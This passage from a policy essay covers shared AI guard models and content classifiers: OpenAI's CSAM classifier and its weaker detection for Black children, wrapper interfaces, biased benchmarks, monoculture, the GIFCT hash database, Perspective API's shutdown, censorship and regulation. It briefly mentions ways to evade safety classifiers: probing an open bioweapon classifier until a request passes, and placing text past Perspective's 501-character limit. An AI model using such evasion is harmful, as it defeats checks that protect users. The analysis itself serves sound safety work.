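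#### OpenAI's image classifier

OpenAI announced an image classifier on November 16, 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier gives one signal for suspected CSAM and another for whether the image may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate it. It is free, but organizations have to apply for access. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. They can use ROOST's free review tool, Coop, for both.

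OpenAI also released a model card, a document that describes how developers made and tested a model and where it falls short. ROOST calls the OpenAI (2026) card the first for a CSAM classifier. That is a little surprising because companies have long relied on these tools, but a maker that publishes its error rates invites criticism and possibly lawsuits, and its competitors don't have to publish theirs.

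Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Suppose the existing tool flags 1,000 images, of which 200 are abusive. With the new classifier, reviewers would check 520 images and still find about 200 abusive ones, so precision would rise from 20% to about 38%. The estimate doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

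Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is a precision figure for those flags only. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That rate partly reflects invideo AI's enforcement policy, since a company might confirm a violation without banning the user. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, which is a recall figure for one type of content. A fourth company couldn't predict its own results from these three, even though all of them used the same classifier for what is supposed to be the same rule.

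#### Where detection is weaker

The most worrying result in the model card is that the classifier's main signal missed CSAM images tagged as showing Black children between 2.5 and 4 times as often as images of children from the other racial groups in the test. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the signal caught about 61.3% of the images of Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other groups. If the test set resembles real traffic, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed on every service that relies on this signal alone.

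Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They still consider the card an advance, because makers of other CSAM classifiers don't publish such figures, and those classifiers may have the same problem or a worse one. They also caution that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's police database, probably have different weaknesses. One of the five authors, Camille François, works at ROOST, which connected the classifier to Coop at launch, so this isn't a fully independent assessment, though it does highlight the least flattering number in the card.

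ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. According to the card, precision on live traffic can be very different from precision on a prepared test set, so each adopter still has to measure precision on its own traffic.

These weaknesses are a reason to share the rule without relying on a single model. If every company used this classifier, an image it missed on one service would get through on all of them. If a second classifier also missed 38.7% of images of Black children, but its mistakes were independent, the two together would miss only about 15%. Real classifiers' mistakes overlap more, particularly if both makers trained on the same archive, but even partly different mistakes would help. It would also be harmful for a free tool to replace one of the market's suppliers, since there are fewer than five.

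#### Where national definitions diverge

Countries also define this material differently. Japan banned possession in 2014 but left out comics and animation, while the UK makes it a crime to possess some sexual drawings of children. SafetyKit's 90% figure is for this kind of content. A Japanese comics site and a British one could use the same labels for photographs but still need different ones for drawings.

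OpenAI tells developers that laws and reporting obligations vary by jurisdiction. The classifier does not determine whether an image is illegal, so a person still has to decide whether a flagged picture is abuse, a lawful drawing, or a photo of a rash that a parent took for a doctor. The common category therefore covers only the large core of CSAM, the photographs and realistic images that nearly every country bans. Companies need to decide separately how to treat drawings.

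Chemical and biological weapons look like another candidate for standardization, since international treaties ban them and no AI company wants to help build one. Meta's definition for this hazard covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse creating such weapons, with nerve gas and anthrax as examples. But the treaties don't specify which answers would enable someone to create one. An explanation of how anthrax spores survive in soil may be routine for a veterinary assistant but out of place in a school chatbot. Releasing such a classifier to everyone is also risky, because an attacker could privately test requests against it until one got through. Limiting access to approved organizations, as in OpenAI's arrangement for its image classifier, would be better than an open download.

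### Common interfaces

A company that wants to change classifiers without rewriting its policy needs a common way to send content and read the result. Any-guardrail, a software library from Mozilla.ai, provides one for many guard models. Each model has a wrapper, a small program that puts the request in the model's own format and converts the answer into a standard object. The object's main field is true if the content may pass and false otherwise.

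The standard object hides some large differences. The table compares the wrappers for gpt-oss-safeguard, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's hosted moderation service, based on Mozilla.ai's documentation pages *gpt-oss-safeguard*, *Llama Guard* and *OpenAI Moderation*.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rules | The company's written policy | Meta's 14 categories | OpenAI's 13 categories |
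| Categories in the answer | One, for any violation | 14 | 13 |
| Score | None | None | One per category |

Suppose the harm-reduction service runs gpt-oss-safeguard with its own drug policy and then switches to Llama Guard 3 to save money. The service's developer removes the policy because the new wrapper doesn't accept one. The rest of the code keeps working and still gets true or false for each message, but those answers now follow Meta's rules, and users may notice the change before the developer does.

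The children's game would have trouble switching in the other direction, because it has to identify which rule a message broke, and the gpt-oss-safeguard wrapper reports every violation under a single category. The game could run a separate policy for each rule, which would require more calls. Its software could instead search the model's written reasoning for the rule, but that method is fragile.

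The wrappers also handle unreadable answers in opposite ways. If gpt-oss-safeguard returns no clear verdict, its wrapper blocks the content and records the failure. The Llama Guard wrapper blocks content only if the answer contains the word "unsafe", so a garbled or empty answer would count as approval. Either choice might be right for some product, but a company that swaps one wrapper for the other could unknowingly change what happens during a malfunction.

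The other two wrappers don't return scores, so a company that had tuned thresholds for OpenAI's service could no longer use them after switching to either one. The Llama Guard model can produce a score, but its wrapper leaves it out.

#### The System One format

The System One format, which became popular through the decision model Jev, comes closer to separating the policy from the model. Each request contains the content and questions about it, and the questions can include the company's policy. Zentropi made CoPE-B-S1 accept the same format. A company could start with Jev, which is only available over the internet, and later move to CoPE-B-S1 on its own servers with the same policy text and nearly the same code. For a service that handles questions about illegal drugs, the move would be a real gain in privacy.

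However, two models given the same policy text won't always assign the same labels, and their scores may differ too. Suppose the harm-reduction service blocks messages that score above 0.8. If the old model scores a message at 0.75 and the new one scores it at 0.85, the service will start blocking that message even though its policy and threshold haven't changed. The company would have to rerun its test set and choose a new threshold.

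A compatible model can also cost more to use, even at the same price per token. Zentropi says nearly all of Jev's imitators need a separate call for each policy question, so a company with many rules could pay several times as much.

The best argument against adopting an interface early is that it may leave out something companies later need. For example, any-guardrail's documentation for these models lists no field for the policy version in its common object. Recording the policy version, model version and threshold with every label would make it much easier to work out why a message that passed in March failed in April. It would also be better for a neutral body to control the format, because competitors would be taking a risk if they built on one that a single vendor could change to suit its own product.

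These problems don't involve values, so two companies with opposite rules on erotica or campaigning can use the same interface without either changing its rules.

### Common tests

Artificial Analysis notes that no common standard exists for evaluating guard models, and it has tried to create something close to one. It ran 7,232 prompts from three public datasets through a range of models and ranked the models by the average of their three F1 scores.

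It did this in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes four of the model families in the ranking. Artificial Analysis says it worked independently and published all its prompts so anyone can check the work. The conflict still matters, because a sponsor can benefit from the choice of datasets alone, without touching the scores. Each dataset counts for a third of the average, so XSTest, with 450 prompts, has as much weight as ToxicChat, with 5,083. XSTest contains many harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as ones about "killing" a computer process, so a vendor whose model handles those well would gain from including it. There is no sign that this happened here, and XSTest is a sensible choice, but someone has to choose the datasets, and vendors are usually the ones with money to fund the work.

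#### One answer key for many policies

The bigger problem is that each prompt had one correct label, although the models followed different rules. Llama Guard 3 ran with Meta's categories, under which erotica is a violation. The gpt-oss-safeguard models ran with Artificial Analysis' policy, under which a steamy scene between adults is safe. If a dataset contains a request for such a scene, either Llama Guard 3 or the gpt-oss-safeguard models will lose credit for following their policy. Artificial Analysis also used its policy unchanged for all three datasets, although each dataset's labelers had followed different instructions.

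ShieldGemma was also at a disadvantage because Artificial Analysis gave it a guideline that covered far more than the four kinds of harm Google had advertised. The guideline was that broad because the datasets were. This fairly tests whether ShieldGemma could replace a broader guard model, but it is a poor measure of how well ShieldGemma detects those four kinds of harm.

The scores Mozilla.ai publishes for its wrappers have the same problem. The figures below are percentages. Lower is better for XSTest and OR-Bench, which measure how often a model wrongly flags harmless prompts.

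| Test | gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation set (F1) | 82.5 | 84.1 |
| WildGuardMix (F1) | 91.6 | 83.0 |
| XSTest (false alarms) | 10.0 | 2.8 |
| OR-Bench (false alarms) | 43.9 | 12.6 |

A policy-conditioned classifier's score depends on both the model and the policy it was given, so it means little without the policy text. Mozilla.ai's table doesn't include the policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard, so the 43.9% doesn't show that the model itself blocks far too much. Adding a paragraph of exceptions for harmless mentions of dangerous subjects might or might not cut that figure considerably.

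A benchmark like this can also spread one organization's norms even after everyone has agreed not to share rules. Vendors advertise their scores, customers choose by them, and developers adjust training to improve them. If the answer key marks erotica as unsafe, a model that lets each company decide whether to allow it will score lower than one that always blocks it. After a few years, most guard models could by default follow the opinions of whoever labeled the popular datasets, even though no company chose those opinions as its policy.

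#### A test that keeps the policies apart

Companies could avoid this by sharing the messages and the procedure but keeping separate answer keys, with each company labeling the messages under its own published policy. A vendor would run its classifier once under each policy and report each score separately, along with a flip score for the messages on which the policies disagree. Artificial Analysis wants future benchmarks to test whether a model follows a policy supplied at run time.

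The labeling would be affordable. If 20 companies each had three people label 1,000 messages, they would make 60,000 decisions. At one decision a minute and $30 an hour, the labeling would cost $30,000 in total, or $1,500 per company. Choosing the messages, settling disagreements and updating the set would cost more than that, and companies would have to replace messages regularly because vendors could otherwise train on them. The total would still be small for an industry this size, and if the companies that buy or download classifiers paid for the work together, no vendor would be sponsoring it.

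One objection is that a table with 20 columns would be hard to read and wouldn't give journalists and buyers the single winner they like. Averaging the columns would bring back the old problem in a milder form, because a policy shared by 15 of the companies would dominate the average. A new company can do without the average by finding the two or three published policies closest to its own and seeing which classifiers do well on those.

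CSAM needs a different arrangement, because nobody can publish the test images and most companies can't lawfully hold them. An organization such as NCMEC, which has legal access, could run each vendor's classifier on the same protected images and release only the scores. In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks of this sort. ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. If that research produces comparable figures by race and age, companies will be able to tell whether the gap OpenAI disclosed is unusual. For CSAM, a single answer key is mostly appropriate, with drawings scored separately.

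### Which of these can be common

All companies can share interfaces and test procedures, because each company supplies its own policy to both. They can also share categories, as long as they use them to organize rules and don't assume that companies using the same category name have the same rule. They can share the rules themselves only where the law already leaves little choice, and even there they should want several classifiers instead of one.

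Publishing full policies, with a few dozen labeled borderline messages for each rule, would be more useful than starting with a shared list of categories. The list will be tempting because it is easy to publish, and companies can sign it without committing to how any particular message should be labeled. With the full policies, the harm-reduction service could look up how a general assistant's maker treats the question about antidepressants, and copy the rule, change it or reject it before running any company's classifier.

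## Deciding who answers for a shared classifier

When a company's own classifier makes a mistake, that company answers for it. Responsibility is less obvious when 40 companies run the same downloaded model and it makes the same mistake for all of them, because the maker never saw the messages and the companies didn't train the model.

### Blocked everywhere at once

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms that share components such as training data. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this with a mathematical model of two hiring firms. Each firm can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate judgment. The shared algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does. But if both use it, the second firm to hire gets no independent assessment of the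 remaining candidates, and the two firms together may end up with worse employees than if each had used its own judgment. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to correlated failures.

Companies that run guard models don't compete for the best messages, so this exact loss doesn't apply to them. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2022) raise an objection that fits these companies better. They worry about people whom every decision-maker turns away because the same algorithm misjudges them each time, even if those people have nothing else in common.

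Suppose a million people each ask five services the same harmless question, and each service wrongly blocks 2% of such questions. There will be 100,000 wrongful blocks in total whichever classifiers the services use, but the classifiers affect how those blocks are spread among people.

| Classifiers on the five services | People blocked at least once | People blocked by all five |
|---|---:|---:|
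| One shared model | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Five models with independent mistakes | 96,100 | 0 |
| Five models that struggle with the same questions | 59,100 | 1,600 |

If the five services make mistakes independently, the chance that they all block someone is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about 3 in a billion. The last row uses the more realistic assumptions that 2% of the questions are hard and that each model wrongly blocks 60% of those and about 0.8% of the rest.

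Most of the 96,100 people in the second row can get an answer elsewhere, but the 20,000 in the first row can't. For someone asking whether tonight's pills are dangerous together, one block is an annoyance, but after five they may take the pills without knowing the answer.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani, Creel and others, proposes a way to measure this. It divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For the last row of the table, the result is about 486,000, even though those five models share only a difficulty with certain questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the general problem that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes. If the baseline allows for hard questions, the five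 models in the last row agree no more than expected.

### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the exclusion objection for hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job no matter how many algorithms the firms use. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first may be the top remaining candidate at the second.

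They concede that the result changes if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. If firms used a variety of algorithms, more people would then get a job somewhere, but only because there would be more jobs, which they consider unrealistic. Guard models do use fixed thresholds, though, and users don't compete for a fixed supply of answers. Their rebuttal therefore doesn't help a company defend a shared guard model.

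Two of their other arguments do help. One is that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all outcomes depend on a single algorithm. For example, the maker of OpenAI's image classifier for child abuse material measured how much worse it does on images of Black children, and a fix would reach every service that installs the update. But this advantage depends on publication, which Rodriguez and colleagues point out is still rare for such classifiers.

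Their other argument is that a monoculture can combine several algorithms into one. If all five services used a majority vote of the five independent models, about 78 people in a million would be wrongly blocked, although every service would block the same 78. With the five models that struggle with the same questions, the figure would be around 13,700, not much better than a single model's 20,000. Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether combining algorithms is practical. For cheap guard models the cost is manageable, but finding five whose mistakes differ is harder.

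Most evidence on monoculture comes from outside content moderation. The largest recent study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was about 15%. The study shows how widely one vendor's disparities can spread, but not how often a guard model blocks the same person everywhere. Measuring that would require records from several services that share both a classifier and some users.

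### Whether separate policies remove the problem

Companies that share a policy-conditioned classifier can each give it a different policy, which removes one source of uniformity. However, the harmful cases are those where every service blocks a message that every policy allows, and varying the policy text won't necessarily prevent them.

Some mistakes happen because the model misinterprets the message. If it interprets slang for a cough remedy as a reference to heroin, it will do so under every policy that mentions drugs. Mistakes in interpreting the policy itself should vary more from one policy to another. Palla and colleagues found that rewording a policy changed which music requests a model got wrong, even when its accuracy stayed the same.

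If half of the wrongful blocks in the example come from misunderstood messages and half from the wording of each policy, all five services would block about 10,000 people instead of 20,000. The true proportion could be very different and probably varies by language and subject.

Leybovich's test gives some reason to think the base model matters a lot, because Perplexity's and Cloudflare's decision models, both built on Qwen, showed almost the same bias about China.

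*Picking on the Same Person* found a less consistent pattern. Sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people, but the effect of sharing a base model varied and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. This suggests that companies that retrain a borrowed guard model on their own labels may have somewhat fewer failures in common than companies that all retrain it on the same public dataset.

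A simple, direct test would be to take messages that 20 companies' published policies all allow, run one classifier on them under each policy, and count the messages it blocks under all 20. Running a second classifier with a different base model would show how many of those messages are simply hard to classify. Until somebody does this, a company whose users would suffer from a wrongful block should have a second model from another family check the first one's blocks, or offer users a quick way to reach a person. Creel's preferred remedy is for firms to add some randomness to their decisions, but that suits guard models poorly because anyone could keep resubmitting a harmful request until it got through.

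### Content cartels and the terrorism database

Companies can also converge on the same rules by agreement. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) gave the name "content cartels" to arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or people without adequate oversight. The essay predates today's guard models, but it mentions Google's Perspective API as a tool that could carry the biases in one platform's data into other platforms' moderation.

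Douek traces how platforms gradually shared fingerprints, or hashes, of more kinds of content. They started with child sexual abuse images, a comparatively clear category. Even then, the shared list caused a serious problem at least once, in 2008, when Britain's Internet Watch Foundation added a rock band's album cover and most people in the UK temporarily lost the ability to edit Wikipedia. By the end of 2016, after European legislators had threatened new laws, the big platforms announced a similar database for terrorist content. "Terrorist" is a much more disputed label, and journalists and researchers have good reasons to share such material.

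The essay identifies four problems. It becomes harder to find out who made a decision and to challenge it. Cooperation makes decisions look more legitimate than they are. Large platforms set standards for small ones, which lack the staff to check each match. And when every platform sets the same limit, the public may assume they all chose it independently.

One of the essay's examples shows why Douek doesn't want platforms to stop cooperating. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with people spreading propaganda for the Islamic State. He struggled to moderate content in Arabic, and one option was to remove all of it. Access to the shared database let him remove the propaganda and leave the rest. A guard model could similarly help a small company that would otherwise block every message containing the name of a drug.

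James Grimmelmann, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell in 2021, largely agreed but added a further risk: platforms might decide they need to know what users do elsewhere on the internet in order to judge their posts. Some companies already share information of this kind for child safety. According to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*, companies in its Lantern program exchange account information, web addresses and signs of suspicious behavior, and had shared over 2 million signals by the end of 2025. The case for this is strong when an adult is grooming children across several platforms. But a wrong signal about an account can affect how several services treat a person, while a wrong label from a shared classifier at least concerns only one message.

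#### The database today

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs the terrorism database. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts 39 member platforms. Seven joined in 2025, including Anthropic, Roblox and TikTok. X, a founding member, left that year. The database held about 2.4 million hashes of around 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents.

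Adding a hash doesn't remove anything from another member's service. Each member decides whether to check uploads against the database and what to do about a match. The database resembles an open-weight guard model in that adopters are formally free to decide for themselves but may not have time to.

Douek's prediction of expansion has partly come true. The database originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. It later expanded to include recordings by attackers, then manifestos and branded propaganda. About 92% of its hashes now have a behavioral label, and three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Douek had named glorification of terrorism as a category that platforms should decide on openly and separately, because the content can be legal and people disagree about where it begins. GIFCT responds that it includes only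 severe material from terrorist and violent extremist actors, and that its thresholds reflect broad agreement among its members.

There are few checks on mistakes. Members can comment on a hash that another member added, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. Most of that feedback agreed with the label, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it covers so few hashes and members may be more likely to comment on certain kinds of content.

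GIFCT requires its members to handle appeals from their own users, but a successful appeal is not among the report's reasons for deleting a hash, which are a member's own review, feedback from another member, new information, and the loss of the original file. Douek had argued that a successful appeal on one platform should correct the shared database for everyone, but this still seems to depend on a member choosing to make the correction.

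GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes an academic consortium's recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT planned to adopt during 2025. *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that GIFCT's members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026 and that its independent advisory committee has a new chair. Meta chairs the board in 2026, as YouTube did the year before. Smaller platforms therefore have more influence than they did in 2020, but technology companies still lead the board, and outsiders advise it.

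A shared classifier raises the same concerns as a shared hash database, but it is harder to audit. Each entry in a hash database affects copies of one item, and an auditor can go through the entries, whereas a classifier's learned boundary affects messages that no one has written yet and gives the auditor no list to check. Companies also don't have to agree to share a classifier. If thousands of developers separately download the same model and keep its defaults, they end up with common rules but no common organization that anyone could join, petition or sue.

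### What happened to users of the Perspective API

A provider can also shut down a shared classifier. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that scores how "toxic" a comment is. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It isn't offering direct help with migration.

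*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service. It focuses on research, but companies that used the service for moderation faced the same risks. The clearest is silent retraining. Jigsaw updated the model without letting users stay on a fixed version. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. A forum that blocked similar text at the same threshold would have blocked about half as much after the update, without changing anything itself.

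An update of that size may have been an improvement, since slang changes and early versions flagged harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". But users of the service couldn't test the update beforehand or tell when it happened. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention, so someone could have avoided detection by putting insults later in the text.

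Hartmann and colleagues say so many depended on it because of its price, its speed, Google's reputation, and the fact that others already used it, which made results comparable. They doubt that it was ever the most valid tool available. Popularity may similarly mislead companies choosing guard models, because people download a model partly because others already have.

It is harder to establish what users did next. The support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API* covers only owners of forums that run on Discourse's software. Discourse's staff said their customers now use a feature in which a general language model sorts posts and can take account of each community's needs. One owner reported that an older Gemini model wasn't good enough for their community and that they had no other toxicity tool. A single thread can't represent all users, but it suggests that some have switched to a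 model that accepts written rules.

Such a change makes the next switch to a new model easier. A company that used Perspective had expressed its policy as a threshold on another company's score, say 0.8, and that threshold is useless once the score is no longer available. A written policy and a set of labeled messages will still work with the next model.

Open-weight models remove the risk of a sudden shutdown or a silent change, because no one else can withdraw or alter a copy that a company already has. But a downloaded model doesn't learn new slang, and its maker can stop releasing updates at any time. The company then has to maintain the model itself or replace it, though it has no deadline.

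### When the policy belongs to a censor

A classifier that can follow any policy can also enforce a bad one, as Chakrabarti and colleagues point out about their own model, CoPE. They cite a 2023 Freedom House report which found that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavored political, social or religious speech. Russia's communications regulator already openly uses such tools.

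This kind of classifier may even be unusually well suited to censorship. CoPE works best with rules that a reader can apply from the text alone, and a ban on "any mention of Tuesday's protest" is easier to apply than a rule against deceptive campaigning. A censor who used to need thousands of labeled examples for each new topic would need only a one-sentence rule, and could start using it on the day of the protest.

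Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest a legal remedy based on a variation on a license called OpenRAIL-AMS. It would let anyone use the model but explicitly prohibit mass surveillance and protect users' privacy, with definitions from United Nations guidance. Anyone who passed the model on would have to impose the same restrictions, and the licensor could restrict access if it found violations.

They acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce and expect them to work mainly where the rule of law is respected. That excludes most of the governments they are worried about. The licensor would see no sign that a regulator was running a downloaded copy on its own servers, and would probably have to sue the regulator in the courts of the regulator's own country. The license could still deter a contractor with customers or assets in a democracy.

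Other guard models have different terms. Meta's Llama license incorporates an acceptable use policy that prohibits various illegal and harmful uses but doesn't single out censorship. The Llama 4 version also withholds rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the European Union. Llama Guard 4 can read images, so a company based there should get legal advice on that clause before building on the model. CoPE's first model is based on Google's Gemma 2, so Google's terms and list of prohibited uses also apply. Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard are under the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict what they are used for.

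The Apache license's permissiveness probably makes little difference to a determined government. In Zentropi's own tests, gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model, followed unusual policies about as well as the company's specialized classifier, CoPE, so a censor could do without CoPE. The permissiveness matters more to ordinary adopters, who can build on an Apache-licensed model without asking whether a future use might break a vague restriction.

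A company that offers a classifier only as an online service could read its customers' policies and refuse the repressive ones. But it would then be deciding which policies are acceptable, and policy-conditioned classifiers are supposed to spread that power beyond one company.

Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that steerable models favor diversity on balance, because small communities that can't afford moderation teams could enforce their own standards instead of a large platform's. They admit that the outcome depends on who adopts the models. It is also plausible that governments would use them to silence people. The benefit to small communities wouldn't make up for that harm, because the volunteers who run a forum are mostly not the people a government silences.

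### What the law asks of the company that borrows

Open licenses generally disclaim warranties and limit the maker's liability, so a company that downloads a guard model is unlikely to recover its losses from the maker. Regulators will usually start with the company whose service the public uses.

#### The EU's Digital Services Act

Three articles of the Digital Services Act matter most here. None of them makes an exception for borrowed tools.

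Article 14 requires an online service to explain in its terms what content it restricts and how, including its use of algorithms and human review. The service must apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. A service aimed mainly at minors must explain the restrictions in a way minors can understand, so the children's game couldn't just link to Meta's list of hazard categories.

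Article 15 requires a yearly report on content moderation but exempts most small companies. If the service uses automated tools, the report must describe their purposes, the safeguards, and indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate. The classifier maker's F1 score on a public test set is a poor indicator for this report. A company that has labeled a sample of its own traffic can provide a better one.

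Article 17 usually requires a service that hosts users' content to give the user a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts something because it is illegal or breaks the terms. The statement must identify the rule, explain why the content breaks it, disclose any use of automation, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. A classifier that returns only "unsafe" doesn't provide enough information for this. One that scores content against each rule separately provides more, but someone still has to connect the score to the facts of the message.

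The act was written with services such as social networks and web hosts in mind. A public message board inside the children's game easily fits that description. It is less clear whether a private exchange with a chatbot does, so a company with only a chatbot may have fewer of these duties. It would still be wise to keep the records that Article 17 implies, because the harm-reduction service can't correct a clause unless it can tell which one led to a block.

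#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to AI systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, so a company that adds a guard model to a shopping assistant has few duties under the act for the guard model itself.

The position changes if the guard model becomes part of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The system's provider must then show that the whole system meets the requirements for accuracy and risk management. The act requires commercial suppliers of components to agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs, but it exempts people who release free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models. A provider that uses a free guard model therefore has the full duty to comply but may have no right to the information it needs to do so. A paid classifier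 with a contract could be cheaper in that situation.

#### China's standard for generative AI

China's 2023 generative AI rules treat a company that offers a service to the public as the producer of the content that service generates. The national standard GB/T 45654, in effect since November 2025, describes how to check that content. It lists 31 security risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state.

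The standard also sets numerical targets. A service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second target limits overblocking, which Western laws rarely put into numbers. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies have good reason to follow it because the authorities assess services before their public launch.

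Llama Guard 4 has no category for most of the political risks on this list, so a company operating in China would need another way to cover them. Qwen3Guard's political category might cover some of them. For a company outside China, that coverage is a drawback, as the false alarms in Taiwan showed. Either classifier can suit one legal system well and another badly, and in both systems the company that runs the service has to notice when the classifier doesn't fit.

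### Who maintains the common tools

An industry association such as GIFCT, a department of one large company such as Jigsaw, or a public charity such as ROOST can run shared safety tools. ROOST maintains open-source software, including the review tool Coop, so a company can keep using and changing the code even if ROOST closes.

ROOST started in February 2025 with support from Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and several philanthropic funders. It announced about $27 million for its first four years, or a little under $7 million a year. For comparison, Douek reports that YouTube spent over $100 million on its technology for finding copyright violations. ROOST can maintain tools and publish guidance on that budget, but it couldn't retrain every guard model whenever slang changes.

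ROOST's model community includes open safety models from different makers. Ponak and colleagues mention Musubi's PolicyLM and two Roblox models, Sentinel and one that detects personal information. Makers still control their models' defaults after joining the community. Musubi decides how PolicyLM learns to read a policy, and OpenAI decides what its models treat as a borderline case. ROOST has influence through the models it recommends, the examples in its guides, and the settings that come with its own tools.

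That influence could become considerable, because a small company that installs Coop and picks a model from ROOST's community may never look at the alternatives. Some of ROOST's backers also make models that it promotes, which gives it the same kind of conflict of interest as a benchmark sponsored by a vendor. There is no sign that this has distorted its choices, and it has publicized unflattering results about OpenAI's image classifier. But trusting ROOST on that record means relying on its current staff. It would be safer to have written rules on how a model joins the community, who approves a change to a default, and how an outsider can object.

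ROOST and Musubi planned to share the findings of their October 2026 workshop with the model community. If ROOST did this continuously, it could provide a way to correct mistakes, which GIFCT's database lacks. When the harm-reduction service overturns a block on a drug question, it could send ROOST the message with personal details removed, along with the policy clause that allows the question. Other companies could then check whether their own copy of the model makes the same mistake, and the model's maker could use the example when developing the next version. Each company would still decide whether its own policy allows the question.
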